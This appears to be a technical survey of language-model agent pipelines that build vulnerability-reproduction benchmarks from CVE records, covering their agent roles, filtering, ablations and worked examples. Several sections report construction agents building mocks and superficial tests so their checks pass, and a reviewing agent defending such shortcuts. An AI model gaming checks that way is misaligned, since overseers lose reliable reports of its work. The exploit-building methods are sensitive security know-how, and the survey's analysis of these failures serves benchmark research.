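# Using Language-Model Agents to Build Vulnerability Reproduction Benchmarks from CVE Reports

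## CVE records and what an executable task needs

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner never intended, such as leak data or run an attacker's code. Since 1999, the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has kept a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own identifier, so that vendors, defenders and researchers know they mean the same flaw. Few entries come with anything a reader could run. A vulnerability reproduction benchmark provides runnable tasks for some of these flaws. Each task contains a working copy of the old, vulnerable software and a program that checks whether someone has triggered or repaired the flaw. Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to test language-model agents, which are systems in which a language model issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Since 2025,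 researchers have also used agents to build the tasks.

The benchmarks are built from CVE records. Early records contained only an identifier, a brief description and a link to further information, according to the CVE Program's *New CVE Record Format Enables Additional Data Fields at Time of Disclosure*. The current format has more fields, though many are often empty. CVE Numbering Authorities, which are organisations authorised by the programme, assign the identifiers and write the records.

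The links in a CVE record usually lead to an advisory, which is a longer notice from the vendor, the maintainer or the researcher who found the flaw. Some advisories give steps to reproduce the flaw, and some point to the patch, the code change that removes it. A record may also assign the flaw a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, where an attacker inserts database commands into an input field. CWE-416 is use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory after releasing it.

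Records seldom include a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the flaw. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which only 4.2 percent of 75,807 CVEs had public exploit code within a year. The omission is partly deliberate, since advisories exist to tell administrators what to update, and people often withhold exploit code for ethical reasons (*CVE-Genie*; Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026).

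### One record beside its finished task

CVE-2025-10686 concerns Creta Testimonial Showcase, a WordPress plugin that displays customer testimonials. The public record, in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-10686 (GCVE-0-2025-10686)* (2025), describes a local file inclusion in versions before 1.2.4 that lets a logged-in user with editor rights make the server load a file of the user's choosing and execute any PHP code in it. The record's only reference, tagged as an exploit, is a page at WPScan, a WordPress security database. Other databases add little. GitHub's advisory, in CIRCL's *GHSA-69J2-G6FF-WW92* (2025), repeats the description but lists no affected packages or CWE category. *CVE-2025-10686* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the type as "Unavailable / Other".

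*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) shows this record next to the task package that its construction agents made from it. A task package is everything needed to run one task. Most of the package concerns containers, which are isolated bundles that hold a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so it runs the same way on any machine. A Dockerfile is the recipe that the tool Docker uses to build an image, the stored copy from which a container starts.

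| What a runnable task needs | In the CVE record | In the task package |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable software | "Before 1.2.4", no copy | Zip file of version 1.2.2 in `task-deps/` |
| Its surroundings | Only the word "WordPress" | `Dockerfile` (WordPress 6.4, PHP 8.1, Apache web server) and `docker-compose.yaml` (a second container with a MariaDB database) |
| Where the flaw sits | Nothing | `task.yaml`, which names the parameter, file and function |
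| A way to trigger it | A link to WPScan | `tests/test_vuln.py` |
| A success check | Nothing | `test_vuln.py`, `test_func.py` and the script `run-tests.sh` |
| A reference fix | Only the number of the first safe version | `solution.sh` |

The plugin needs WordPress, which in turn needs a web server, a PHP interpreter and a database. The flaw can be exploited only once somebody can log in as an editor. The Dockerfile therefore installs a command-line tool for managing WordPress, unpacks the plugin and copies in start-up scripts, while `docker-compose.yaml` delays WordPress until the database responds.

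The instructions in `task.yaml` read like a complaint from a site owner. The plugin picks a template based on the request parameter `layout`. The owner changed its value from "layout-5" to something containing "../", which means "go up one folder" in a file path, and saw error messages suggesting that the plugin was reaching outside its template folder. Luo and colleagues describe their task texts as bug reports that force an agent to diagnose from ambiguous symptoms, but this one also gives the agent much of the diagnosis by naming the PHP file and the function that builds the path.

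Each task is scored with two test files. Before the repair, `test_func.py` must pass because the software works, and `test_vuln.py` must fail because the flaw is present. After `solution.sh` applies the repair, both must pass. An agent tested on the finished task must make both pass with its own repair.

### Why researchers want runnable flaws

One working environment can test both attack and defence. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws that had earned bug bounty rewards and derives three kinds of task from their environments: finding a new flaw, exploiting a given one, and patching it. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90 percent of the flaws and exploited 32.5 percent. Model developers now rely on such measurements. The system cards for new Claude, Kimi and GLM models include results on CyberGym, a benchmark described below, and OpenAI has adopted *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee,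 Liu and colleagues, 2026) for its newest models.

A benchmark that takes months to assemble by hand can also lose most of its usefulness within a year as agents improve. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) released 40 critical web-application CVEs in March 2025, and the best agents exploited at most 13 percent of them in five attempts. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on version 1.0, according to figures collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026). Auditors later found validity problems in the original evaluation design, so the two scores show only roughly how quickly agents improved.

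Testing older security tools also requires runnable vulnerabilities. Many vulnerability datasets are lists of code fragments that a person or script has labelled vulnerable, with no way to run the code. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites a manual check that found 60 percent of the labels correct in DiverseVul, 51.7 percent in CVEfixes and 25 percent in Big-Vul. With a runnable version, one can check a label by running the PoC before and after the patch. The same procedure can test automatic repair tools and bug-finding tools.

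The newest use of executable tasks is training models. Luo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 work through more than 1,000 generated tasks, recorded its steps, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on the recordings. Qwen3-32B's score on their own benchmark, LiveCVEBench, rose from 5.3 to 35.8 percent. No group has manually produced as many tasks as training needs.

### Reproduction by hand

The standard reference for how long manual reproduction takes is a 2018 study by Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*. Five experienced analysts spent 3,600 hours, or just under ten hours per error, on 368 memory errors in Linux software, 291 of which had CVE identifiers. Later papers cite the study loosely. CyberGym gives its figure as about 5 hours per flaw, CVE-Factory gives more than 10, and CVE-Genie credits the work to 43 experts,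 who only answered a survey.

In the study, the analysts first worked only from the published reports and default assumptions, such as a Linux release from the year of the report and the usual build commands. Reports from any single popular security forum were enough to reproduce between 4.5 and 43.8 percent of the flaws, depending on the forum. Combining all the references raised the share to 54.9 percent, and manual debugging and guesswork raised it to 95.9 percent.

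Even after pooling, 95.1 percent of the cases lacked at least one required piece of information. The most common gap, details of installation options and configuration, affected more than 87 percent of cases but was the least harmful, because an experienced analyst could often fill in those details from common sense. The more serious gaps were a missing PoC (11.7 percent) and missing instructions for triggering the flaw (26.4 percent).

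For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues report that setting up the application and completing a working exploit took 5 to 24 person-hours per CVE, or 200 to 960 hours for the 40 tasks. One task that closely resembles the Creta case is CVE-2024-4223, a missing permission check in Tutor LMS, another WordPress plugin. They put the web server and the database in separate containers, read the patch to find the vulnerable address, and wrote a request that bypasses the login and deletes entries from the database. BountyBench required similar work, plus tests that the system still functions and a code review by fellow authors at each step. Zhang and colleagues call this work "highly labor-intensive".

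### The route through OSS-Fuzz

Before agents could do this work, researchers automated it by choosing flaws for which the hardest parts already existed. Many of these parts come from fuzzing, a testing method that runs a program on many random inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzing works best with a sanitizer, a compiler tool that adds checks to a program so that a memory error stops it immediately and produces a detailed report. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source projects continuously since 2016. It builds each project with sanitizers, saves any input that causes a crash, alerts the developers and keeps checking until the crash is gone. By May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. Each vulnerability has a build script, a crashing input that serves as a PoC, and an approximate fix date.

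Old build scripts stop working, however, as libraries change or disappear. Mei and colleagues found that 63 percent of the historical versions they tried no longer built with existing tools. Their system ARVO, which first appeared in 2024, repairs such builds. It now reproduces 6,138 vulnerabilities in 311 projects, 81 percent of those attempted, and supplies a vulnerable and a fixed container image for each. Rerunning the OSS-Fuzz records also showed that 1,518 of 10,440 contained a wrong crash or a wrong fix, and that more than 300 flaws marked as fixed were still open.

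ARVO is a collection of flaws, with no instructions or scoring. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turns such flaws into 1,507 tasks, 1,368 of them from ARVO. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds projects daily, so the fix must be among a single day's code changes. A binary search finds the first change after which the PoC no longer crashes the program. GPT-4.1 then rewords the developer's note on that change into a description of the flaw. The tested agent receives this description and the unpatched code, and must write its own PoC. It succeeds if the sanitizer reports a crash in the unpatched version and none in the patched one.

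This success check is easy to run and needs no human judge, but it limits the approach mainly to memory errors in C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves and sanitizers can catch their mistakes. The Creta plugin is written in PHP, and when it loads the wrong file, the server may return an ordinary web page without anything crashing. Ullah and colleagues count only four CWE categories in ARVO and four in CyberGym. Wang and colleagues defend the restriction because memory errors make up more than 70 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. That is a fair reason to study memory errors, but benchmarks restricted to them don't show how agents handle web applications, where a successful attack may look like normal traffic.

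Another objection is that OSS-Fuzz reaches a project through a harness, a small program that passes raw bytes to one part of the code. *AgenticRepair* (2026) prefers SEC-bench to both ARVO and CyberGym because people do not normally use software through a harness. The SEC-bench Pro paper also argues that an agent can succeed by altering bytes, with little need to understand how an outside user could reach the flaw.

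### Pipelines that use agents

Agents can start from flaws for which nobody has kept a working build. SEC-bench still depends on sanitizers but uses ordinary bug reports as its source. CVE-Genie, first published as *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), and CVE-Factory write a separate success check for each flaw, which makes it possible to cover web software and other programming languages. SEC-bench Pro applies the approach to browser engines and the Linux kernel.

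Other projects use agents for only part of the job. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) keeps the OSS-Fuzz route and uses agents to find and run each project's own tests. *NICE* (2026) has agents write build recipes for flaws that already have a public PoC. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the PoC itself. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) presents LSCBench, in which an agent drafts specifications for coding tasks in places where a real project once had a flaw, to test whether other agents write the code securely. *ReproBench* (2026), by contrast, tests agents on reproduction itself. The agent gets a CVE identifier for a flaw in a connected device's firmware and has to reproduce the flaw from there.

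The table lists the pipelines that produce environments or tasks, by date of first publication.

| Date | Pipeline | Input | Languages or targets | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | SEC-bench | Public vulnerability records with bug reports | C and C++ | Container image, PoC, reference fix |
| September 2025 | CVE-Genie | CVE identifier, with source code and any advisory or patch | Many languages | Vulnerable environment, PoC, success check |
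| February 2026 | CVE-Factory | CVE record and linked pages | Many languages | Full task package for repair |
| May 2026 | SEC-bench Pro | Tracker reports with a PoC and a fix | V8 and SpiderMonkey browser engines, Linux kernel | Vulnerable, fixed and latest images, with PoC |
| June 2026 | CyberGym-E2E | OSS-Fuzz findings | Mainly C and C++ | Tasks covering discovery, PoC and patch |
| June 2026 | NICE | CVEs with a public PoC | Linux software | Recipe for the vulnerable environment |
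| October 2026 | LSCBench | Projects with a known flaw, its fix and tests | Several languages | Coding tasks with hidden functional and security tests |

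## How the pipelines divide the work among agents

The jobs required to turn a CVE into a task depend on each other, so an error in the build may show up only when the PoC fails. Luo and colleagues also report that reproducing one CVE often takes more than 200,000 tokens (pieces of words), the most that a model such as OpenAI's o3 can take in at once. Three of the four main pipelines therefore give each job to a separate agent with its own instructions and pass on only the results.

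The pipelines also differ in what decides that a job is finished: a manager agent, a critic (an agent that reviews another agent's work) or a script that runs tests.

| Pipeline | Agents | What they pass on | Who decides that a stage is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Manager, builder, exploiter, fixer | Build script, PoC, patch | The manager, using sanitizer reports |
| CVE-Genie | Summariser, planner, three developers, three critics | Summary of the CVE, setup instructions, PoC, success check | The critics, plus one script |
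| CVE-Factory | Analyzer, Generator, Builder, Validator, Solver, Checker | Notes and the files of the task package | Scripts run by an orchestrator |
| SEC-bench Pro | A coding agent for each bug report | Container recipes, PoC, crash output, patch | Two automatic checks |

### SEC-bench: a manager with three workers

Before SEC-bench's agents start, scripts collect the bug report, set up a container for the project, and add simple commands for building the program, running a PoC and testing a patch. A manager agent then assigns work to three other agents in a fixed order.

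The builder gets the old code to compile and hands over a build script, a list of required libraries and a patch for any compilation errors. The exploiter looks for a PoC in the bug report and runs it. If the report has none that works, the exploiter studies the code and writes one. The fixer goes through the developers' commits (saved code changes), which often mix the security fix with unrelated edits, and reduces them to a single patch. It writes its own patch if none of theirs works.

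After each job, the manager checks the result against set objectives and either moves on or returns the job with comments, up to a maximum number of rounds. The sanitizer must report the expected error when the PoC runs on the vulnerable code and stop reporting it after the patch, so the manager does not have to rely on the workers' own accounts. A failure at any step ends the attempt, because the next worker would have nothing to work on.

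### CVE-Genie: developers and critics

CVE-Genie has no manager. Each CVE passes through four modules in a fixed order, inside a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer).

1. The Processor gathers the material. A script downloads the latest affected version of the software, along with the description, CWE category, patch and advisory. An agent called the Knowledge Builder condenses these into a summary for the later agents.
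2. The Builder sets up the software. A planning agent, the Prerequisite Developer, reads the code and describes what a correct installation should look like, but it cannot run programs or change files. The Setup Developer then carries out the plan.
3. The Exploiter writes the PoC as a Python script and shows that it works on the installed software.
4. The Verifier writes the success check, which must print a secret string, or "flag", if the PoC triggers the flaw. A script called the Flag Checker runs it to see whether the flag appears.

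Each of the last three modules has a critic that reads the developer's log or script and either accepts the work or explains what is wrong.

Ullah and colleagues chose the models and wrote the critics' instructions by trial and error. They ran several models as developers on a set of 60 CVEs, listed the mistakes they saw, and instructed the critics to look for those mistakes. o3 wrote the best exploits, but as a critic of exploits it rejected correct ones and gave too much weight to code formatting, so they used the smaller o4-mini for that role. For the setup, o4-mini does the work and o3 reviews it.

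In the trials, the Setup Developer usually corrected small faults, such as incomplete testing, after one round of feedback. But sometimes it had built a mock, a simplified stand-in for the real software, and this problem persisted even after five rounds. The system therefore allows only one round of feedback for the setup and one for the exploit. The success check gets up to five attempts.

### The sqlparse run

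The run on CVE-2024-4340 is a simple example of these steps. The flaw is in sqlparse, a Python library that splits database queries into their parts. Heavily nested input makes one of its functions call itself until Python stops it with a `RecursionError`. An attacker can use this to make a program unavailable to its users, an attack called denial of service.

The record lists all versions before 0.5.0 as affected, so the Processor's script downloaded version 0.4.4. It also collected the patch and an advisory that already contained a PoC. The Knowledge Builder used these to write a summary, tracing the flaw to the `flatten()` method in `sql.py` and noting that nested square brackets would trigger it.

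The planning agent listed the project's folders and read several files, including the README and `sql.py`. It concluded that the library needed no database or other service, and that installing version 0.4.4 would make the setup correct. The Setup Developer installed that version with `pip install sqlparse==0.4.4`, then wrote a short PoC and ran it. The Setup Critic confirmed that the version was right, that the PoC demonstrated the flaw, and that the agent had not planted a vulnerability of its own.

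The Exploit Developer checked the version again, ran the PoC, and turned it into a script that takes a number as input. Given 10,000, the script passes sqlparse 10,000 opening brackets followed by 10,000 closing ones, and the library fails inside `flatten()`. The Exploit Critic accepted the exploit. The Verifier Developer's first success check was too easy to fool, so the Verifier Critic sent it back and then approved a stricter version. CVE-Genie stored a snapshot of the virtual machine with the exploit, the success check and the agents' conversations. The whole run took five minutes and cost $0.27.

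Few cases have both a PoC in the advisory and software that installs in one command. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* describes a run on Lunary, a web application that needed a working PostgreSQL database and a running server. The run took 20 minutes and cost $1.68.

### CVE-Factory: separate parts, then alignment

CVE-Factory's agents have more freedom. Each one is a full session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and can freely explore, run commands and edit files within its working directory. A central Orchestrator starts the agents, runs the test scripts and passes messages between them.

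Three agents first produce the parts of the task package:

- The Analyzer reads the CVE record, follows its links and searches the web. It writes one set of notes for everyone and four more for particular agents. It can also end the attempt if the software is proprietary or the source code is missing.
- The Generator writes the task instructions, the two test files, the reference fix and a list of what the environment needs.
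- The Builder creates the containers from that list, without access to the tests or the fix. Luo and colleagues hide these files so that the Builder cannot fake an environment that merely produces the expected results.

Three more agents then make the parts work together. The Orchestrator starts the environment and runs both test files. Only the vulnerability test should fail at this point. If either result is wrong, the Validator looks for the cause and repairs the environment, and after three failed retries the Orchestrator drops the CVE. Once both results are right, the Orchestrator applies the reference fix and runs the tests again. If either fails, the Solver corrects the fix or the tests. The Checker then examines every package, including those that pass, for mocks, tests that only search the source code for certain text, and leaked answers. Finally, the Orchestrator runs the complete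 test once more.

An agent ends its turn with one of three signals. It sends "continue" when it considers its work finished, "error" when it considers the CVE impossible to reproduce, and "pause" when it finds a fault in a file. With "pause", it also names the file and gives the reason. The Orchestrator records which agent wrote each file and sends that agent a request to fix it. For example, if the Validator finds that the Dockerfile needs rewriting, the Builder rewrites it and the Validator then resumes.

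An agent's "continue" takes effect only if the Orchestrator's scripts also succeed. But those scripts run tests that the agents wrote, so a mock of the program with matching tests can pass. Agents can also pass on a bad decision in their notes. For one CVE, the Analyzer chose a mock because it judged the real program too complex, and the later agents followed that choice. Luo and colleagues found that even the Checker sometimes defended such shortcuts when it should have rejected them.

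### SEC-bench Pro: one agent and two outside checks

SEC-bench Pro gives its agents a narrower job. Its scripts keep only bug reports that come with both a PoC and a fix, so no agent has to write either. A coding agent receives the report, the PoC and instructions that name the program to build, the options it may use and the type of error to expect. The agent builds the browser engine or Linux kernel as it was when the bug was reported, runs the PoC, and adjusts build settings and library versions until the crash matches the report.

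The agent produces a bundle with container recipes for the vulnerable and fixed versions, the PoC, the patch and the crash output. Because an agent might invent the crash output, its instructions require text captured from a real run. Scripts then run the PoC several times on both versions. The vulnerable version must show the expected type of crash at least once, and the fixed version must block the PoC every time.

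Lee and colleagues divide this process between an agent, which does the building, and scripts, which judge the results. They describe no manager or critic. To add a new target, they write a short description of where its bug reports are, how to build it and what its crashes look like.

### What happened when researchers removed parts

Three of the teams tested their designs with ablations, experiments that remove or merge parts of a system to see how this affects the results. The table gives the results as numbers of CVEs, some calculated from published percentages.

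| System and sample | Version tested | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie, 15 CVEs | Full system | 15 |
| | Without the planning agent | 13 |
| | Without the Knowledge Builder | 9 |
| | Without critics | 8 |
| | Without feedback | 5 |
| | Single agent | 0 |
| CVE-Factory, 31 CVEs | Full system | 28 (90.3%) |
| | First three stages merged | 22 (71.0%) |
| | Last three stages merged | 18 (58.1%) |
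| | CVE-Genie, for comparison | 15 (48.4%) |
| | Single Claude Code agent | 0 |
| SEC-bench, 50 instances | Full system | 13 (26%) |
| | Single agent | 7 (14%) |

In CVE-Genie, feedback mattered most. In the earlier trials, 3 of the 16 valid exploits and 4 of the 15 valid success checks became valid only after criticism. These gains are modest, but a CVE has to get through every module, so small losses at each one add up. Without feedback, a developer also could not correct a script after it failed to run.

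Judging by Ullah and colleagues' description, the "without critics" test removed only the critic that reviews the success check, and counted a CVE as reproduced once it passed the Flag Checker. Successes fell by seven, and the paper reports a 47 percent rise in false reproductions, which are tasks that the pipeline reports as successful but that do not contain or test the real flaw. Seven is 47 percent of 15, so most likely the system still reported success on all 15 and seven of them were false. If so, the critic's main contribution was to catch bad tasks.

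Without the Knowledge Builder, agents had to work from raw advisory text and ran out of context more often. Removing the planning agent reduced the number of reproduced CVEs by only two, which could easily be chance.

The choice of sample exaggerates all of these drops. Ullah and colleagues selected the 15 CVEs because they had complete records and because the full system had already reproduced them consistently. This guaranteed the full system a perfect score, which any change or bad luck could only lower. The sample also left out any CVE that the full system failed to reproduce but a simpler design might have. Luck did affect the results, as one run failed because an agent had changed a system setting, and a fresh attempt succeeded.

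For CVE-Factory, Luo and colleagues drew a random sample of 31 CVEs from those used in CVE-Genie. When one agent did the first three stages, it had to keep the instructions, tests, fix and containers consistent, and it sometimes ignored format rules or left files unfinished. Merging the last three stages did more damage because faults in the environment, the tests and the fix all appeared together in one final run, and the agent often could not untangle them even with three times the usual time limit.

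The 90.3 percent may overstate CVE-Factory's advantage over CVE-Genie. Luo and colleagues do not say whether anyone checked these successes by hand. On a larger set of 554 CVEs, CVE-Factory reported success at almost the same rate, 90.1 percent, but human reviewers rejected 187 of its 499 successes. If reviewers rejected the same share here, about 18 of the 28 would remain, not far above CVE-Genie's 15. The share rejected here may be smaller, because inaccessible software caused some of those rejections and all of CVE-Genie's CVEs have public source code. Luo and colleagues also do not say which models CVE-Genie used in the comparison. If it ran on its original o3 and o4-mini, part of the gap could come from CVE-Factory's newer Claude models.

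### Can a single agent do the whole job?

Ullah and colleagues conclude from their ablation that "standalone LLMs are currently unable to reproduce CVEs end-to-end". The single agent was at several disadvantages in the test behind CVE-Genie's zero, so the two zeros in the table support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to.

According to the extended version of the paper, the single agent ran on o3 with all the tools and all the information about the CVE, and was instructed to work through setup, exploit and verification in turn. It could make 100 tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file. In the full system, each agent that uses tools can make 60, or 240 in total for the four developers before any repeats. The single agent also had no critic and no feedback. A fairer comparison is between the single agent and the version of CVE-Genie that kept its separate agents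 but had no feedback. That version reproduced five CVEs and the single agent reproduced none, which still favours dividing the work, but by much less than the full system's 15.

Luo and colleagues report that their single Claude Code agent failed to complete any task, but they don't give details such as its instructions or time limit.

SEC-bench provides the best-controlled comparison. It built a single agent and its full multi-agent system on the same agent software, OpenHands, and ran both on 50 randomly chosen instances. The single agent completed 14 percent, at an average cost of $0.72 against $0.82 for the full system. The full system completed only six more instances, which is weak evidence for a large benefit. Most of its advantage came from building the software (90 percent against 72) and preparing the patch (81.2 against 58.3, among cases that got that far). The two were nearly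 equal at producing a working PoC, at 35.6 and 33.3 percent. SEC-bench also prepares the container in advance and uses sanitizers to judge the result, which makes the job easier than starting from a bare CVE record.

All of these single-agent tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models can work alone for much longer. In SEC-bench Pro's evaluation, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 received the source code of a browser engine or the Linux kernel, the type of flaw and the type of error to produce, but not the PoC or the location of the flaw. Within 90 minutes per task, it wrote working PoCs for 201 of 344 vulnerabilities. It averaged between 173 and 297 tool calls per task, depending on the target, so CVE-Genie's limit of 100 would have stopped many of these runs early. The model also made a large difference, as the same agent solved 134 with the earlier GPT-5.4.

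This covers only part of the work, because the agent was given software that was already built and a way to test its PoC. In SEC-bench Pro's construction process, an agent rebuilds the software but already has the PoC. Together they show that one agent can do either of the two hardest jobs, writing the PoC or rebuilding the software, on very large programs, but not that it can do both from a CVE record and also write a sound success check.

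That last job is the strongest reason to keep some division of labour, even with better models. An agent that writes both the PoC and the check can make the two agree without reproducing the real flaw. Apart from using a single agent, the changes that caused the largest losses in the ablations were removing feedback in CVE-Genie and merging the testing stages in CVE-Factory. Both results suggest that a capable agent working alone would still need an outside check on its work at each step.

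## Choosing CVEs and gathering their details

The CVE list gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone, according to Luo and colleagues. Each pipeline applies rules that discard most CVEs before an agent tries to reproduce any. These rules depend largely on how the pipeline checks its results. SEC-bench uses sanitizers, which restrict it to memory errors, while CVE-Genie and CVE-Factory can accept almost any type of flaw if the software is available.

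| Pipeline | Where the CVEs come from | What a CVE needs |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source software | A C or C++ project, a bug report and sanitizer output |
| SEC-bench Pro | Browser bug trackers and two Linux kernel programmes | A PoC and a linked fix |
| CVE-Genie | CVE list, June 2024 to May 2025 | Public source code |
| CVE-Factory | CVE list, May to December 2025 | A high reproduce score, a place in a monthly sample and a model's approval |

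SEC-bench uses scripts to follow the links in each OSV entry to bug reports on GitHub, Red Hat's Bugzilla or the Chromium tracker. It keeps only CVEs with an available sanitizer report, which cuts 38,201 entries to 898. Lee and colleagues chose C and C++ because much critical infrastructure depends on these languages and sanitizers are reliable for them, though they list the restriction as a limitation.

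SEC-bench Pro has the strictest entry rule, which requires every report to already have both a PoC and a fix. Lee and colleagues also look for serious flaws. For Mozilla's SpiderMonkey engine, they take bugs rated high or critical and add flaws from security advisories, the Pwn2Own hacking contest and the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Of the 103 flaws in Google's V8 engine that reached the final dataset, 86 had qualified for bounties totalling $1.54 million. The Linux flaws come from kernelCTF, which rewards people for kernel exploits, and syzbot, which fuzzes the kernel automatically.

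CVE-Genie's rule is much looser. A CVE qualifies if its references include a GitHub link to the source code, or if it lists affected versions whose source code is public. Ullah and colleagues do not filter by language, weakness type or operating system, so their 841 CVEs include seven that cannot run on the pipeline's Ubuntu machine because they need Windows, macOS or Microsoft's web server.

CVEs can also be filtered by publication date. Ullah and colleagues used only CVEs disclosed after the training data of o3 and o4-mini ended, so that the construction agents could not recall an exploit from training. The project page for *LiveCVEBench*, the CVE-Factory benchmark from HIT-SCIR-LACG and Kuaishou Technology, describes the same precaution for the agents being tested. This precaution works only for models whose training ended before the CVEs appeared, so a fixed set of tasks loses this protection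 as new models come out.

### CVE-Factory's reproduce score

CVE-Factory filters in three steps: a score, a sample and a review by a model. The score estimates how easily a CVE would run in a Docker container. A script calculates it by searching the record for keywords, such as "exploit" or "commit" in a link, or the name of a router maker. These are the main rules:

| What the script finds | Points |
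|---|---|
| A link to a PoC or exploit | +30 |
| Evidence of exploitation or a PoC in CISA's data | +20 to +25 |
| A link to a patch or commit | +15 |
| Attack details in the description | +5 |
| Python or Node.js | +20 |
| PHP or WordPress | +15 to +18 |
| Java, Go or Rust | +5 to +12 |
| C or C++ | +2 to +5 |
| An operating system such as Windows or iOS | −30 |
| Firmware or a connected device | −50 |

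A CVE with a public PoC, a linked patch and no other evidence would score 65 if it were in a Python library, 47 to 50 in a C program, and −5 in router firmware.

The second step draws a sample of 100 CVEs, apparently for each month. First, the script goes through the 25 weakness types that MITRE, the organisation behind the CWE list, ranks as most dangerous, and takes the two CVEs with the highest reproduce scores in each. It then fills the remaining places by a composite score:

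`final score = base score + 30 × (danger ÷ 57) + 2 × CVSS + diversity bonus + novelty bonus`

The base score is the reproduce score from the table. "Danger" is a number for how dangerous the CWE type is, and CVSS is the standard severity rating from 0 to 10. The diversity bonus is 20 points for a CWE type not yet in the sample and 10 for a type with fewer than three CVEs. The novelty bonus is 10 points for a new repository. No repository or group of related CWE types can have more than ten CVEs.

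The Creta plugin's record, CVE-2025-10686, has a base score of 88. Luo and colleagues do not itemise the score, but most of it can be traced. The WPScan link adds 30 points, CISA's note that a PoC exists adds 20 to 25, and the use of WordPress adds 15 to 18. Even with 5 points for attack details, the total is at most 78. The description mentions both PHP and WordPress, so the script may have counted them separately, and 30 + 25 + 15 + 18 equals 88.

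The plugin's CVSS rating of 7.2 adds 14.4 points. The CWE field is blank, so the danger term is presumably zero. If this was the first CVE from its repository, the novelty bonus brings the total to 112.4. A diversity bonus could raise it to 132.4, depending on how the script treats a blank CWE field. Without a CWE, the CVE probably also could not fill one of the places reserved for the 25 most dangerous types. An incomplete record makes a flaw less likely to be selected, even though the flaw is just as dangerous.

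The formula gives severity little weight. A CVE's CVSS score can add at most 20 points, fewer than a single link to a PoC adds. Even the reserved places go to the CVEs of each type that look easiest to reproduce.

In the third step, Claude Code reads the metadata of the sampled CVEs. It removes those that cannot run in Linux containers or that repeat another CVE's attack pattern, and sorts the rest into three tiers by value. This left 554 CVEs from 345 repositories and 52 other sources, such as WordPress's plugin directory.

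None of these steps guarantees that the vulnerable version can still be downloaded. Human reviewers later found that the agents had built mocks for 42 of the CVEs the pipeline reported as successes, because the real software was unavailable. For example, the repository had been deleted or the vendor charged for the software.

### From links to a brief

After selecting a CVE, a pipeline has to turn scattered web pages into a form that agents can use. Otherwise, the agents that build the software and write the PoC would have to read long advisories, discussions and code changes themselves. SEC-bench's bug reports alone average 921 words, partly because they include crash output.

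CVE-Genie's script finds advisories by picking out links whose addresses contain words such as "security", "advisory" or "bounty", then copies the text of those pages. This takes little compute, but it can miss a researcher's blog post whose address contains none of these words. The Knowledge Builder, running on the small model o4-mini, then arranges the material under headings for the weakness type, the affected versions and settings, the root cause, the code changes in the patch, and the steps of the exploit. If the advisory has no exploit, the agent outlines what one might involve. This gives the later agents a starting point, but it also puts a guess in the same document as published facts.

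CVE-Factory first converts the record from JSON into a short text file without timestamps and administrative tags. Its Analyzer can also search the web, so it depends less on the references in the record than CVE-Genie's script does.

SEC-bench Pro needs less interpretation of bug reports because it draws on only a few sources. Each bug tracker has an adapter, code that extracts the title, description, severity, PoC and fix and stores them in the same layout. SEC-bench also has custom scripts for different trackers, but its bug reports come from many projects and are less uniform. Lee and colleagues cite a study of 1.9 million GitHub issues in which 33 percent ignored the project's template.

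CVE records often give a range of affected versions, not a specific release. For the Creta plugin, the main version field contains only "0", and the list of affected products adds "< 1.2.4". An agent still has to find out which releases before 1.2.4 exist and where to download one. CVE-Genie takes the latest affected version, which worked for sqlparse because GitHub still had that release.

Deleted repositories are the most obvious case of missing pages, but agents may also be unable to reach pages that still exist. Many web applications rely on installation guides hosted elsewhere, and CVE-Genie's agents could not open these from their offline virtual machine. Ullah and colleagues report that this repeatedly caused builds to fail.

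**Unreliable PoCs.** Lee and colleagues report that nearly 40 percent of disclosures lack a working PoC or need manual repair, citing the 2018 study by Mu and colleagues. The figure probably combines that study's cases without a PoC and those without instructions for triggering the flaw. Some public PoCs are also dangerous to run. Researchers have found hundreds on GitHub that were fake or malicious. An agent therefore can't treat a link labelled "exploit" as evidence that the exploit works. Yet CVE-Factory awards 30 points for such a link before anyone has run the code.

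**Bad decisions in the brief.** For CVE-2025-5895, CVE-Factory's Analyzer noted that it had selected only one file because the repository was complex. Luo and colleagues found that most of the mocks and superficial tests remaining at the end of the pipeline came from early decisions like this one.

### What happens when information is missing

Ullah and colleagues tested how much CVE-Genie depends on each source of information. They used the same 15 CVEs as in their ablation, all of which had an advisory, a PoC and a patch. They removed either one source or everything except the description, and gave the system three runs to reproduce each CVE. In a separate case study, they removed the same information from the sqlparse CVE.

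| Information available | Reproduced, of 15 CVEs | sqlparse: time and cost | sqlparse: input that triggered the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15 | 5 minutes, $0.27 | Nested square brackets |
| No patch | 10 | About the same | Nested square brackets |
| No advisory or PoC | 11 | 9 minutes, $0.67 | Nested square brackets |
| Description only | 9 | 20 minutes, $4.50 | The word `select`, then nested round brackets |

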